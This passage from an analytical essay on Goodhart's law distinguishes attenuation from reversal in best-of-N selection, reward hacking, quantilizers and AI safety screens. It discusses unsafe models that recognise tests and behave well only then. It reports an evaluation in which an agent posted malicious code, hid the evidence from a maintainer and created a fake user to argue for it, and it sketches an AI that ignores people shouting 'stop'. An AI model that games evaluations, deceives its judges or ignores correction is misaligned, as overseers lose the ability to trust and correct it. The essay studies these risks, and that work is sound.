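Their guarantee for best-of-N also shows how harm can grow with N. Let ε be the rate at which the reward model and the true preferences disagree about a random pair of answers. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely, so the reward model and the true preferences can disagree about at most N·ε of the comparisons that involve the winner. This limit is useful only for very accurate reward models. If ε is 20%, the limit reaches 100% at five draws, and the best reward model in the MATH-500 experiment misranked 19% of pairs of right and wrong answers.

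As a simple alternative, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and picking one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With N = 1,000 and M = 50, the pick is from the top 20. As N grows, the method approaches a random pick from the best-scoring 1/M of all possible answers, so extra draws locate a fixed cut-off more precisely instead of making selection stricter. Their guarantee for this method depends on M·ε and does not get worse as N increases.

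In the leaked exam, best-of-N reached at most 5.85, at N = 6, and fell towards 5 with more draws. A random pick from the top 40% of a large pool averages 6.5, better than best-of-N at any N. But someone has to choose M, and a bad choice does harm at every N. For example, a random pick from the top 10% would average only 5.

Best-of-Tails, which Hsu and colleagues published in 2026, is meant to make this kind of choice automatically. As Gui and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how heavy the tail of the scores is and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavier. It needs no labelled answers, but the scores alone cannot show whether the extreme ones belong to right or wrong answers. Yano and colleagues point out that best-of-N can keep improving under a heavy-tailed score if right answers have the heavier tail, in which case caution would reduce accuracy. Gui and colleagues could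 not compare Best-of-Tails with their own cap because the benchmark lacked some of the data the method requires.

### Beyond the size of the pool

A curve that is still rising at N = 32 may not still be rising at N = 10,000. Suppose that one in every 10,000 of a language model's answers, on average, is wrong but gets the highest possible score, and that without such answers best-of-N would be right 80% of the time at both values of N. A set of 32 answers would include at least one of them about 0.3% of the time, and a set of 10,000 would about 63% of the time. Accuracy would therefore stay close to 80% at N = 32 but could fall far below that at N = 10,000.

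| | N = 32 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the draws include such an answer | 0.3% | 63% |
| Accuracy of best-of-N | 79.7% | 29% |

A study that recorded 32 answers to each of 500 problems would have 16,000 answers, and one or two would be of this kind. They would lower the measured accuracy at N = 32 by about 0.3 points, far less than the sampling error of nearly 2 points.

Gui and colleagues prove that this problem affects pools of every size. For any curve measured up to K draws, another possible score curve gives almost the same results up to K, but under it accuracy eventually falls back to that of a random pick. The averages that rose up to 8,192 draws therefore don't show what would happen with a million.

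On the problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy with Skywork Qwen3 1.7B was slightly higher at 256 draws than at 32, and most of the collapse came after 1,024. A researcher with a pool of only 256 answers would therefore have missed the collapse.

Extrapolating past the pool requires an assumption about how the scores of right and wrong answers are distributed at the extreme. The logarithmic plot of wrong answers' scores, described earlier, can make such an assumption more or less plausible, but it also stops at the highest score in the pool. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against ever extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of recorded answers. A developer who intends to draw 10,000 answers per problem should record at least that many for a sample of problems and check whether the top scorers are right.

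## Why discussions of Goodhart's law confuse the two effects

A developer who plots true value against the number of draws can see whether harder selection still helps. Most discussions of proxies lack such a plot and rely on Goodhart's law instead. Writers have used that name for a reversal, in which further selection does harm, but also for the claims that a measure has stopped being informative, that it overstates what selection achieves, or that further selection does nothing.

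### What the main texts claim

The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her article *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about audit in British universities, and she was citing an essay on accountability by Hoskin. In the next sentence, reproduced in the encyclopaedia entry *Goodhart's law*, she writes that the more people expect students to get a 2.1 (an upper-second-class degree), "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances".

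The adage is a claim about information. If half of all students used to get a 2.1 and 95% now do, an employer learns little from seeing one on a CV. Today's students may know more than their predecessors, less, or the same amount. Strathern also thought that audit could do damage, and her abstract says it has a life of its own that "jeopardizes the life it audits", but that further claim about universities doesn't follow from the adage.

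OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* quotes the adage and warns against optimising a proxy too much. The falls in gold score described earlier support this advice for reward models, but the adage doesn't explain it. If a measure has only become uninformative, optimising it further wastes effort but does no harm, so stopping early wouldn't give a better result.

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, divided the law into four mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant expanded the following year:

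- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error.
- Extremal: selection leads to extreme cases, where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the selector intervenes and breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: somebody with different goals breaks the link.

Regression to the mean belongs to the regressional type. Garrabrant considered this type by far the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, because it occurs whenever proxy and goal differ at all. He advised anyone facing only this problem to keep choosing the highest scorer. His taxonomy therefore places attenuation, which he described as mostly harmless, under a law that many people associate with harm.

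Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper uses several standards for what counts as a Goodhart effect. It opens with metrics used so heavily that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", which covers plateaus and reversals. It then defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. But their model of the regressional type has normal error, and they say that candidates above a high cut-off still have a higher expected true value than they otherwise would, so selection in that model is neither ineffective nor harmful.

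The relationship between a proxy and a goal can collapse without harm to the goal. In one of their causal examples, a teacher alters pupils' grades, which makes the grades useless as a measure of learning, but the pupils have learned exactly as much as before.

A "strong version" of the law, drawn from machine learning, makes the much larger claim that over-optimising a proxy eventually causes a reversal, leaving the goal far worse than if nobody had optimised at all. It is based on overfitting, where a neural network keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. In a small demonstration, models with 4, 10 and 10,000 adjustable parameters learned from the same ten data points. The 10- and 10,000-parameter models both passed through every point, but the smaller one gave wild predictions elsewhere, while the larger one gave sensible predictions between the points.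 They had the same perfect proxy score but very different true values, so even in this setting heavy optimisation doesn't guarantee harm. The extension to schools, science funding and politics is by analogy, without measurements.

### Overestimates and better candidates missed

People who hear that a proxy fails under pressure often think of a chosen candidate who turned out worse than the score suggested. This can happen even when selection is perfect. Suppose every score is exactly ten times the true value. Every good candidate's score is then far too high, and the overestimate grows as selection gets stricter. But the score still ranks candidates correctly, so each stricter cut-off selects a better group.

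Another common complaint is that the proxy missed the best candidates. Garrabrant's description of the regressional type includes this effect. The top few per cent by score have a lower average true value than the top few per cent by true value. In the normal example with equal variances, the gap between the two groups grows as selection gets stricter:

| Share selected | Mean true value, chosen by score | Mean true value, chosen by true value | Gap |
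|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.75 | 0.51 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 2.67 | 0.78 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 3.37 | 0.99 |

The gap nearly doubles, and so does the true value of the people chosen by score. A growing gap is a good reason to look for a better proxy, but not to use this one less strictly.

Basketball illustrates both effects. The best players in the world are rarely the tallest, but over most of the range of heights, a coach who had to pick strangers by height alone would do better with taller ones. At the extreme, the relationship between height and ability probably reverses. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.

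### Correlation among the selected

Strathern's word "discriminator" and the definition in the 2018 paper both suggest measuring correlation. If a score no longer correlates with true value among the people who passed, it seems natural to conclude that selection has stopped working.

The normal example shows why this doesn't follow. Stricter selection narrows the range of scores, which weakens the correlation but leaves the slope of the score curve at one half. When selection tightens from the top 0.1% to the top one in a million, the correlation falls from 0.25 to 0.18, but mean true value rises from 2.38 to 3.50.

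El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in the normal case the correlation between proxy and true value among the top share α shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(log(1/α)). They describe the selector as "essentially fine" as long as α is above about exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by that of true value. For a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 in the whole pool, this limit is the top 12%. The correlation is weak beyond that limit, but expected true value keeps rising. Narrowing the selection from the top 12% to the top 1% raises mean true value from 1.50 to 2.40 standard deviations.

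If the correlation is negative, however, some stricter cut-off must lower the selected mean, by the covariance formula in the section on independent error. A stricter cut-off can also lower the mean when the correlation is positive. Suppose the selected group contains equal numbers of candidates with scores of 80, 82 and 95, whose true values are 6, 4 and 7. The correlation between score and true value is 0.67, but raising the cut-off from 80 to 82 lowers the mean true value from 5.67 to 5.5. To find out whether a particular stricter cut-off would do harm, a selector has to compare the means at the two cut-offs directly.

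El-Mhamdi and Hoang define weak and strong Goodhart's law in two ways, which disagree about the normal case. In their abstract, the law is weak when over-optimising is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. In the formal part of the paper, it is weak when the correlation among the selected is near zero and strong when it is negative. They label the normal case very weak. The correlation does tend to zero there, but their plot shows the goal rising steadily, so over-optimising is not useless. They give the same label to exponential error, where the goal does plateau.

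When the error follows a power law and the true value is bounded, the correlation turns negative and then returns to zero as selection becomes extreme, while expected true value rises and then falls back to the baseline. The correlation also tends to zero in the normal case, where expected true value grows without limit. The limit of the correlation therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases, but expected true value does.

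### Worse than the peak and worse than the start

A fall in true value can begin from a high peak and still leave the selector better off than a random choice would. Garrabrant's mathematical illustration of the extremal type is a good example. Proxy and goal follow a joint normal distribution, except that no candidate can lie outside a circle centred on zero. Candidates with very high scores are close to the edge of the circle, where there is little room for a high true value as well. With a correlation of 0.8 before the cut and a circle of radius 3, the score curve is:

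| Score | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true value | 0.80 | 1.44 | 1.28 | 0.58 | 0 |

Garrabrant describes strong optimisation in this example as actively working against the selector. It does do worse than milder selection, since the gains eventually disappear. But the average of the whole pool is also 0, so even the most extreme selection does no worse than a random pick, and the "strong version" of the law would need a different example.

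*Constructing Goodhart* reserves the term "Goodhart effect" for results worse than not optimising at all, which it says are surprisingly hard to produce in a model. If the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, more optimisation still helps on average. It proposes that the harm comes from a trade-off. In the old story it uses as an illustration, managers judged Soviet nail factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

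Whether a trade-off does harm depends on the starting point. A factory that begins with a randomly chosen mould is as likely to be making nails too large as too small, so pressure to make more nails may well improve both their number and their size. Real factories have usually made all the easy improvements already, so getting more of one quality means getting less of another.

A simple model from the discussion of the post makes this precise. Value is x + y, managers can measure only x, and the factory can reach any point with x² + y² ≤ 2. Maximising x always leads to the same place, x = 1.41 and y = 0:

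| Starting point | Value at the start | Highest value on the way | Value after maximising x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average) | 0 | – | 1.41 |
| x = 0.2, y = 1.4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.41 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |

The same final state is much better than a random starting point but worse than the starting point of a factory that was already well run. Two people could agree on every number and still disagree about whether optimising the proxy made things worse, because one compares the result with a random starting point and the other with the status quo.

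The word "catastrophic" has caused a similar misunderstanding. Kwa and colleagues use it for a return to the baseline. One reader objected that the word suggests an outcome much worse than average, and that an AI company could take the theorem as proof that the worst case is harmless. The respondent said the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network learning a new task completely loses its ability at an old one but does no worse than chance at it. The respondent also questioned whether the baseline is always harmless. If the baseline is a very capable system acting at random, returning to it might be a disaster.

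### Results about training applied to selection

Overfitting is the main evidence for the "strong version", and it arises when an algorithm adjusts a model. Selection from a fixed pool is a different process. Garrabrant's question on an online forum, *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*, prompted an experiment that separates the two processes.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network on random data and treated its output as the true value. They trained a second network, the proxy, to match the first at 50 sampled points. They then drew a million random points and moved a copy of each by 50 small steps, each in the direction that most improved the proxy score. Among points with the same proxy score, the adjusted ones had a lower true value than the random ones. But when the researchers trained the proxy to match the first network's slopes instead of its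 outputs, the adjusted points had the higher true value.

In another test, the point with the highest proxy score was chosen from each set of 100 random points. At any given score, these winners had the same average true value as other random points. This is expected, because selecting by score changes how often each score occurs but not the average true value at that score. Adjusting the points step by step did change that average, lowering it in one set-up and raising it in the other.

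Neither set-up shows a reversal, because the comparisons hold the proxy score fixed. The adjusted points usually reached higher scores, so they could have had a higher true value overall even in the first set-up. The experiment shows that a theorem about cut-offs doesn't guarantee anything about training, and that a failure in training is weak evidence about cut-offs.

Manheim and Garrabrant give an example with the same structure from wind power. Choosing the windiest of several sites for a windmill doesn't affect the wind, but building many windmills there slows it, so the earlier measurements no longer describe the site.

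### The case for one label

There are good reasons to keep attenuation and reversal under one name. Both can occur because a high score selects for error as well as for true value. Heavy tails can turn attenuation into reversal without any new mechanism. Thomas and Kwa's theorem concerns the regressional type and uses the same model of true value plus independent error that Garrabrant used for his benign case.

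*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes a family of distributions in which the change depends on a single number, c. Suppose the densities of true value and error are both proportional to exp(−|x|^c), and a candidate scores 10. The table compares two ways of reaching that score, either with a true value of 5 and an error of 5 or with 10 from one source and 0 from the other. It gives minus the logarithm of each probability density, leaving out a constant, so a lower figure means a more likely explanation.

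| c | 5 + 5 | 10 + 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 (heavy-tailed) | 4.5 | 3.2 |

When c is above 1, a high score is probably a mixture of merit and luck, but when c is below 1, it is probably nearly all one or the other. Someone who had seen only ordinary scores might have trouble telling which case they were in, and Garrabrant's advice to keep choosing the highest scorer could be right in one case and wrong in the other. On this view, calling regression benign assumes something about the tails that few people check.

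Heavy-tailed error produces a reversal in the limit only if its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value. If true value and error have the same distribution, then by symmetry each accounts for half of any score on average, however heavy the tails. The score curve is then the straight line s/2, so harder selection keeps helping.

### The case for two labels

Attenuation requires only discounting the winner's score, while reversal requires choosing a different winner or selecting less strictly. Calling both effects "Goodhart's law" makes it easy to choose the wrong remedy, such as lowering an exam's cut-off when the exam's only fault is noise.

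Many people who discussed Thomas and Kwa's result also doubted that heavy-tailed independent error is the usual cause of serious failures. The reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* who called independent noise a poor model gave the example of smiling faces. A smile is decent evidence of happiness in ordinary life, but it would have no connection with happiness in a world full of lifeless copies of human faces. Another commenter thought catastrophic cases were much more likely to come from dependent error than from heavy tails. In an exchange with the reader who objected to the word "catastrophic", one of the post's authors called the extremal type more important overall but said it was not what they had been trying to model.

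The causes also have different remedies. One commenter suggested averaging several independent evaluations to smooth out heavy tails. This would help, but less than the comment implies. If errors follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the average of ten independent errors exceeds a given large size about 100 times less often than a single error does. But the tail keeps its power-law shape, so a reversal would still happen, only later. Averaging does not correct a mistake that all the evaluators share. If ten judges all take a smiling copy for a happy person, their average score is as high as one judge's would be.

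Measurements on reward models support the commenters' view, though not decisively. Gold scores have fallen in many experiments, yet the rewards that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. But independence can roughly hold in some settings, and there the tail theorems describe the relevant risk.

The dispute is easier to settle if the name of a mechanism doesn't also imply an outcome. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) criticises earlier taxonomies for mixing mechanisms with processes and puts them in separate categories. Outcomes need their own category too, because each of Garrabrant's mechanisms can lead to more than one. For example, regressional error gives attenuation under a normal distribution and reversal under a sufficiently heavy-tailed one.

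A change of regime can also be harmless to a selector. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. Damage predictions based on such a gauge would be badly wrong in a storm, but as long as stronger winds still give higher readings, the site with the highest reading is the windiest. Even gaming can help, as in the earlier example where the university announced a cut-off so high that only strong applicants found it worth cheating.

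## Which AI safety claims need reversal and which need only attenuation

Safety researchers draw many conclusions from the gap between an AI system's scores, such as its safety-test results, and its true safety. Some of these conclusions hold whenever the score is noisy, while others also require that selecting harder on the score lowers true safety.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The chosen system's score overstates its safety | Attenuation |
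| A system can pass a threshold that its true safety falls short of | Attenuation |
| Better measures are worth paying for | Attenuation |
| Developers should stop optimising early even if more is free | Reversal |
| A random pick from the top scorers is better than the top scorer | Reversal |
| A stricter screen can admit worse systems | Reversal |
| Optimising a nearly right objective is worse than not optimising | Reversal below baseline |

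A claim that depends on reversal can still be well supported, but it requires a reason beyond the fact that the proxy and the goal differ.

### Scores, thresholds and better measures

*Goodhart's Curse*, an online article about an idea from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from the optimizer's curse, which ordinary noise is enough to cause. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score. In the normal example with equal variances, the released version has an expected score of 2.64 and an expected true value of 1.32. The developer should discount the score but was right to release that version.

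*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in November 2026 that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended. This warning, too, needs only attenuation. In the normal example, only 18% of the candidates who score 2 or more have a true value of 2 or more. Raising the cut-off to about 3.5 brings the average true value of those who pass up to 2, whereas under reversal a higher cut-off could lower that average.

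In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with one of the inventors of RLHF, Patel summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models. Lu and Smits's theorem supports improving the measure even without reversal, because reducing the error never harms the selected group if the share selected stays the same. In the normal example, halving the error's standard deviation raises the mean true value of the top 1% from 1.88 to 2.38. The developer would gain as much by keeping the old measure and selecting the top 0.1%.

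### Hackable proxies and stopping early

Attenuation can justify stopping optimisation if further draws cost money. In the normal example, going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises the winner's expected true value from 1.77 to 2.29, which may not be worth ten times the computation. But if the extra draws are free, a developer should stop only if more draws would do harm.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, recommend limiting either optimisation or the set of policies an algorithm can choose from. They base their argument on a formal definition, in which a proxy is hackable if some policy A has a higher proxy reward than another policy B but a lower true reward.

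One of their examples is a cleaning robot. Cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, but the proxy only counts rooms. Cleaning the attic and bedroom gets a proxy reward of 2 and is worth 2.5. Cleaning just the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 1 and is worth 3, so the proxy is hackable. Yet it is safe to maximise:

| Rooms cleaned (proxy reward) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
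| Average true reward | 0 | 1.83 | 3.67 | 5.5 |

The score curve is a straight upward line, and a robot that fully optimises the proxy cleans the whole house, which is the best possible outcome.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can choose among all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true reward rank policies differently, and neither is constant, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. Restricting the choice to policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't help, because small changes are still possible among them.

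The theorem therefore applies to nearly every imperfect proxy, including those that cause only attenuation. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". But they write that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", a conclusion that requires reversal, which their theorem doesn't establish. They suggest that future work should weight each misranked pair of policies by how likely an optimiser is to encounter it, which would bring the definition of hackability closer to expected true value.

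True reward has fallen in some experiments. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in five of the nine settings in which they optimised a proxy. Because they built those proxies by hand, this shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

Better support for reversal comes from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who derive it from heavy-tailed error, and from Gao and colleagues, who observed gold scores falling under continued optimisation. The advice to stop early is therefore well supported for training against small reward models. It is weaker as a general rule for best-of-N, where average accuracy with good reward models was still rising at 8,192 draws.

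### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers proposes a way to optimise less strongly. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper*, 2015). It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top share q.

Restricting the choice to the top share q of actions rules out the rest and makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before. If the hidden harm from an action is never negative, the restriction can therefore multiply the expected harm by at most 1/q. That limit is 10 times for a pick from the top 10% and 100 times for a pick from the top 1%. It holds regardless of how the harm is distributed or how it is related to the proxy.

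Best-of-100 also makes any action at most 100 times as likely, but its expected proxy score is lower than that of a random pick from the top 1%. If proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution, the expected scores are 2.51 for best-of-100 and 2.67 for the random pick. Taylor proves that no method with the same 100-fold limit has a higher expected proxy score than the random pick.

A separate claim, that the random pick is better on average than the top scorer, does need reversal. In the normal example, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% gets an expected true value of 1.88, which is 0.41 less than the 2.29 expected from the top scorer of 1,000 draws. In the leaked exam example, where the top scorers include cheats, a suitable quantilizer beats best-of-N.

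Taylor is concerned with goals that leave something out, like those of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If the designer can't say where the hidden harms lie, they might all come from the top-scoring action, though Taylor doesn't argue that the top scorer is usually worse. A quantilizer protects against this possibility, but it may lose some value when the proxy is merely noisy. That loss can be worth accepting even if reversal is unlikely, as long as the possible harm is large enough.

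*When to use quantilization* sets out when the insurance is worthwhile. It writes true value as the proxy plus an unseen part, and asks which strategy guarantees the most in the worst case:

- If the unseen part can be arbitrarily bad but never good, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee.
- If it can be arbitrarily good but has a limited downside, picking the top action can give a better guarantee.
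- If it can be arbitrarily bad or arbitrarily good, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee.

For example, suppose proxy scores are roughly standard normal, the highest available score is 4, and ordinary actions do an average of 0.01 units of hidden harm. The quantilizer's best guarantee is about 1.94, which it gets by picking at random from the top 2.5% of actions. If no action can do more than 2 units of hidden harm, the top action guarantees 2 and is the better choice. If one action might do 100 units, the top action guarantees only −96.

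When hidden effects can be good as well as bad, an acceptable average can conceal large harms. Suppose 1% of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another 1% have a hidden cost of 1,000. These effects cancel out in the base distribution, but if the top 10% by proxy includes all the harmful actions and none of the beneficial ones, a random pick from that 10% has an average hidden cost of 100.

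Taylor also shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. Two picks from the top 10% can make a given pair of actions 100 times as likely as before, and six picks can make a given sequence of six a million times as likely. If harm comes only from a long sequence of steps that each look harmless, limiting each step offers little protection.

A commenter on *When to use quantilization* compared quantilizers to paying teachers a bonus when their pupils' test results reach a set level, instead of paying more for every extra mark. Good teachers who care about their pupils could then earn the bonus without teaching to the test. The reply was that the quantilizer's guarantee assumes a fixed amount of fake performance among the candidates. If all the teachers game the test as much as they can, the guarantee doesn't hold for a random pick from those above the threshold.

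### A stricter safety screen

Suppose 10% of candidate models are unsafe. Scores on a safety test are normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for safe models, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for unsafe models. The table shows what happens to 100,000 candidates, and what the unsafe share would be if both groups had a standard deviation of 1.

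| Cut-off | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that pass | 47,500 | 15,200 | 2,300 | 160 |
| Unsafe models that pass | 2,500 | 910 | 230 | 38 |
| Unsafe share of those that pass | 5% | 6% | 10% | 24% |
| Unsafe share with equal spreads | 3% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

At a cut-off of 3, the screen doesn't change the mix, because the same share of each group passes. At 4, the models that pass are more than twice as likely to be unsafe as a random candidate. When the two groups have equal spreads, each stricter cut-off improves the mix.

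Even with unequal spreads, a stricter cut-off always reduces the number of unsafe models that pass. A regulator who has a fixed list of candidates and mainly wants to limit the number of unsafe models in use might still prefer a cut-off of 4. The share of passing models that are unsafe matters more to a company that keeps producing candidates until one passes and then releases it. It would need about seven candidates on average to pass a cut-off of 2, but about 630 to pass a cut-off of 4. Few companies could train 630 large models from scratch, but a company might well test 630 saved versions or sets of instructions.

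The result is also sensitive to the spread. If the unsafe models' standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1.5, the unsafe share at a cut-off of 4 is only 3.4%. By the reasoning behind the two-group formula, the screen becomes useless only at a cut-off of 6, which about one in 3.5 million safe models would pass. So a slightly wider spread among unsafe models is no reason to avoid strict tests.

Measuring these spreads for whole models would require many models that evaluators already know to be safe or unsafe. The closest evidence comes from individual answers to mathematics problems, where Yano and colleagues found that wrong answers usually had a wider spread of scores than correct ones. This makes the unequal case plausible, but wrong mathematics answers are a poor guide to how unsafe models score on safety tests.

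Models that recognise tests could change the upper tail more directly. Suppose a fifth of the unsafe models know when they are in a test and behave well only then, while the rest have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The outcome depends on how the models that recognise the test compare with the safe ones:

| Cut-off | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share if they score like safe models (mean 1) | 4.8% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
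| Unsafe share if they score higher than safe models (mean 2) | 6% | 8% | 14% | 27% |

If unsafe models that recognise the test score the same as safe models, the unsafe share levels off at 2.2% as screening gets stricter. A reversal, in which stricter screening raises the unsafe share, requires them to outscore safe models. This might happen if safe models behave normally during the test and make occasional honest mistakes, while the unsafe models take special care. The share of models that recognise a test therefore doesn't determine whether stricter screening does harm. Evaluators would also need to compare those models' test scores with their behaviour when they don't detect a test.

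Field reports that Christiano described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a software-sharing site, to complete a challenge. The agent then tried to hide the evidence from the code's maintainer and created a second agent, posing as a user, to argue that the request was reasonable. An AI system that deceives the people judging its work can raise its score in the cases where its behaviour is worst. But a single incident shows only that this is possible, not how unsafe models score in general.

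### Worse than not optimising

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as a reversal below baseline. It argues that a definition should cover only reasonable proxies, which it takes to be those correlated with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the model before training. It also argues for a threshold on true reward, so hacking occurs only if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its repaired rewards never lead to hacking. A reward can meet this standard and still show a reversal, because true reward can rise and then fall without dropping below that of the reference policy.

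*Goodhart's Curse* needs reversal for its claim that powerful optimisation magnifies small mistakes in a goal until the results are very bad. It concedes that noise alone isn't enough, since picking the highest proxy score is still the best strategy in the normal case. It adds that nobody has yet stated the exact conditions for the curse convincingly.

Reversal, the stronger premise, can occur when low-value actions have noisier estimates. Suppose five possible actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is correct on average. The highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about 90% of the time, so choosing it yields −$17 on average, compared with −$5 for a random pick. If all ten estimates had the $100 spread, choosing the highest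 would be better than choosing at random, so the harm comes from the link between low value and noisy estimates.

*Goodhart's Curse* gives a reason to expect bad outcomes to have the noisiest scores in AI systems. A system that learns human values from examples will be least accurate about situations unlike those examples, and a powerful search will reach more of those situations. The argument assumes that most of them are also bad for people. It is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about what such systems would encounter rather than on measurement.

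Designers could make an AI treat its current goal as an uncertain estimate and avoid actions whose value it is unsure of, but *Goodhart's Curse* describes how this remedy could fail. Suppose the designers define human values as whatever human brains most want. While the AI knows little about brains, it is cautious and treats people's objections as evidence. Later it scans a brain, concludes that brains most want heroin, and no longer learns anything from people shouting "stop". It is no longer uncertain about the definition, even though the definition was wrong from the start. In this scenario, the caution protects people only while the AI is uncertain about the things its designers got wrong.

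*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that optimising an incomplete goal can leave people worse off than they were at the start. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and a robot optimises a proxy that omits at least one of them. The robot can always raise its proxy score by taking resources from an omitted attribute, so if it settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level.

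They illustrate this with a content recommendation system. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below 0, so the starting value is 16. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, both end at 7.1 and the others at 0, for a total of 14.1. The value can reach 20 on the way, when all four are at 5.

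Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions for unlimited losses. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and an attribute that the proxy leaves out must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns help produce the first condition. Suppose the sum of two attributes, x and y, cannot exceed 0, and the robot maximises x alone. The table compares a case with diminishing returns, where the value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), with a case where the value is x + y. Both start at x = y = 0.

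| | Start | y can fall to −1 | y can fall to −3 | y can fall to −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with diminishing returns | −2 | −3.1 | −20.1 | −148.4 |
| Value with constant returns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With diminishing returns, each further gain in x adds less value and each further loss of y removes more, whereas with constant returns the robot can trade one for the other indefinitely without doing any harm.

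Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore supply the stronger premise, through assumptions about resources, attributes and how long optimisation continues. How well these assumptions describe a real AI system is an empirical question. Their remedies depend on changing them. If the robot leaves the attributes the proxy omits as they are, and the proxy correctly measures the value of the others, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. If people keep updating the proxy to include whatever matters most at the time, a robot that doesn't waste resources can steadily increase true value, as long as it changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

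In the model, a proxy that leaves out a single attribute can be disastrous even if it includes a hundred others, while a small mistake in the weights can be almost harmless. In the earlier factory model, where the value is x + y and cannot exceed 2, someone who maximises x + 1.1y by mistake still gets 1.998, whereas someone who leaves out y gets 1.41. Anyone who argues that slightly wrong goals lead to disaster therefore has to explain why the error is like a missing attribute rather than a slightly wrong weight.

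### Rare disasters

Average results can improve while disasters become more common. Suppose a planner scores plans by usefulness, which follows a standard normal distribution. One plan in 100,000 would cause a disaster but scores higher than every ordinary plan. The table shows the effect of choosing the highest-scoring of N plans.

| | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average usefulness if no disaster occurs | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
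| Chance of disaster | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected true value if a disaster counts as −100 | 1.53 | 2.41 | 2.21 |
| Expected true value if a disaster counts as −1,000 | 1.44 | 1.51 | −6.7 |

Someone who measures only usefulness would see steady improvement as the number of plans to choose from grows. If the true value also includes a loss of 100 for a disaster, the same choices show a reversal between 100 and 1,000 plans. If the loss is 1,000, selecting from 1,000 plans is far worse than picking one at random.

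Harder selection can therefore be dangerous even though every measured average is rising. The disagreement may be about what counts as true value, in which case more data on average usefulness can't settle it. Testing the chosen plans can help, but only with enough tests. An evaluator who tested 100 winning plans at N = 1,000 would have a 37% chance of seeing no disaster.

A quantilizer limits this risk without identifying the dangerous plans. A random pick from the top 1% has the same 0.1% chance of disaster as best-of-100 and slightly higher usefulness. Whether 0.1% is acceptable depends on the size of the loss, which the quantilizer's guarantee does not cover.

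### Christiano's warning about training for high scores

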